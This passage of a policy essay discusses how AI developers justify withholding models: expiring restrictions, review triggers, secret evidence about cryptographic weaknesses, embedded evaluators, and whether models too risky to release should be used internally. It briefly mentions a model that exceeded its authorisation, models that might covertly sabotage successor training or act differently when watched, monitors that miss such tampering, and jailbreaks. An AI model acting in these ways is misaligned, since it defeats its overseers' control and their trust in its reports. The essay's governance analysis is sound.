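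California's SB 53 tries to correct this incentive. Singer and colleagues explain that the law requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks and gives government bodies the means to check those disclosures. For a disputed restriction, policymakers could go further and assign each party the part of the burden of proof it can best meet. Critics would name a milder measure, as in WTO disputes. The developer would then test it, and the government would show any secret intelligence to a reviewer with security clearance.

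### Restrictions that end unless someone renews them

A restriction based on thin evidence is easier to justify if it is short, because it does less harm and leaves room to correct a mistake. With an expiry date, a developer can restrict access in the first month because of a plausible worry, but needs stronger evidence to renew the restriction in the fourth.

A restriction can also be tied to a condition instead of an end date. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until the systems running it met a new security standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026). A condition keeps a restriction from lapsing while the danger remains, but a vague condition can keep it in place forever. Setting both a condition and a date avoids some of this trouble. The restriction ends when the condition is met, and if that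 hasn't happened by the date, someone has to justify continuing it.

Regular reviews help, but AI may move too fast for them. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider updating the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them sooner if a model's abilities or risks change. Leading open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months on cyber tasks, so a comparable open-weight model may appear before the first scheduled review. Specific triggers for review would catch such changes sooner.

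| Trigger | What changes | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches the restricted one on the task that caused concern | e falls | Widen access |
| A new safeguard withstands expert attack | The weaker measure improves, so e falls | Offer a hosted version to the public |
| Defenders have installed fixes for the worst flaws | p and L fall | Widen access |
| Testers find a jailbreak that works on many harmful requests | The weaker measure gets worse, so e rises | Tighten access until there is a repair |

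If the weights become public automatically when an access limit expires, a missed deadline can cause an irreversible release. A safer default is to widen hosted access first and require a separate decision to publish the weights.

### Evidence that nobody can publish

Publishing the evidence of a danger can sometimes be dangerous. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

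These claims have some outside support. CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate* (2026) reports that Britain had already agreed with the US National Security Agency that recent AI advances pose a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the American advice was consistent with warnings that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had been issuing for some time. Two rival companies and two governments agree on the danger, so it is very unlikely to be invented.

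Others can't tell from this how worried to be. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him but that he couldn't give details. According to Gongora's *Digital security* (2026), he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common systems, was affected. Without the details, people have speculated.

There is also little public evidence about how long secrecy can work. Two companies made these discoveries separately, so a third group could probably make them too. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, but Britain's timetable runs to 2031 for the highest-priority services and to 2035 for the rest. If a rival needs two or three years to find the same weaknesses, secrecy will mostly protect those who adopt the newer standards before then.

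Outside evaluators can check secret evidence by working inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) connects the agreements with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments include independent assessments of safety controls. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.

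The terms of publication determine how much the public learns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

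Redactions can weaken a finding even when the evaluators are independent. METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that sceptics faulted the study's rigour, partly because Anthropic removed so much data from the public version. Two of the sceptics and the essay's author work for Anthropic's competitors, but the sceptics are right that readers can't check a calculation without its data.

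None of these evaluators has the job of deciding whether an access limit is necessary. OpenAI's first assessments concern training, internal use and safeguards. With similar access, evaluators could compare a restriction with milder measures. Even if the test results had to stay secret, they could publish which measures they tested, what access they had and when the restriction should end, since little of that would help an attacker.

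### Who gains from each answer

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in the outcome. Limits on open weights protect companies that charge for hosted models. In June, Anthropic called for the option to slow frontier development. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) said that any market leader would like its competitors to stop catching up, though it judged Anthropic's leaders sincere. On the other side, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives", and his company sells chips to AI developers.

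Researchers can have commercial interests too. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, including Meta. *Trust but Verify* does disclose that one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI.

A company's interest in a claim changes how strongly the claim counts as evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a company would call a restriction necessary 90% of the time when it was, and 60% of the time when it wasn't. Someone who starts with even odds should be only 60% confident that the restriction is necessary after hearing the claim. If the company would call an unnecessary restriction necessary only 10% of the time, because withholding a model costs it sales, that confidence should be 90%. A developer's warning therefore deserves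 more weight when it delays the developer's own product than when it would mainly delay a competitor's.

### Too dangerous to release but safe enough to build with

A developer loses less by withholding a model if it keeps using the model internally, especially to build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public has had the model for at least 90 days.

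Patel argues that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model. If a monitor can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, it can't be trusted to catch the model sabotaging the training of its successor. On this view, any problem a company must solve before public release is one it must also solve before letting the model work on its successor. Patel would still give developers time to build safeguards, and would have accepted internal use of Mythos for AI research as long as the public had Fable, the version with strong safeguards.

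The argument applies well to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI held that model back partly because it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, and that failure is at least as worrying inside a company's research systems. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe everywhere but sets an extremely high standard for what it ships to users, which implies a lower standard for internal use. July's intrusion at Hugging Face also began with internal tests.

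It fits misuse less well. Mythos Preview was dangerous to make public because some members of the public are criminals, and a company can keep criminals out of its research team more easily than out of its customer base. A model that obeys every instruction might be disastrous to release but fairly safe when used by a few closely supervised engineers. Filters that stop bioweapons requests are also designed to detect different signs from those of a model secretly altering training data, so success at stopping the requests is limited evidence that a company could catch the tampering.

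AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of Patel's case persuasive but doubted that a trouble-free public period would be much evidence that a model is safe to build with. That doubt is well founded, because ninety days without trouble would be weak evidence against rare failures, and a model might behave differently when it has access to its successor's training. Requiring a public period could also tempt a company to release a model too early, since each day it held the model back would delay its next one.

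The better reason to consider Patel's rule may be its effect on incentives. At present, a developer can call a model too dangerous for the public while keeping much of the model's value, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the warning is sincere or just convenient. Under the rule, a developer that gave this warning would lose its best research tool, so the warning would be much stronger evidence that the developer believed it.
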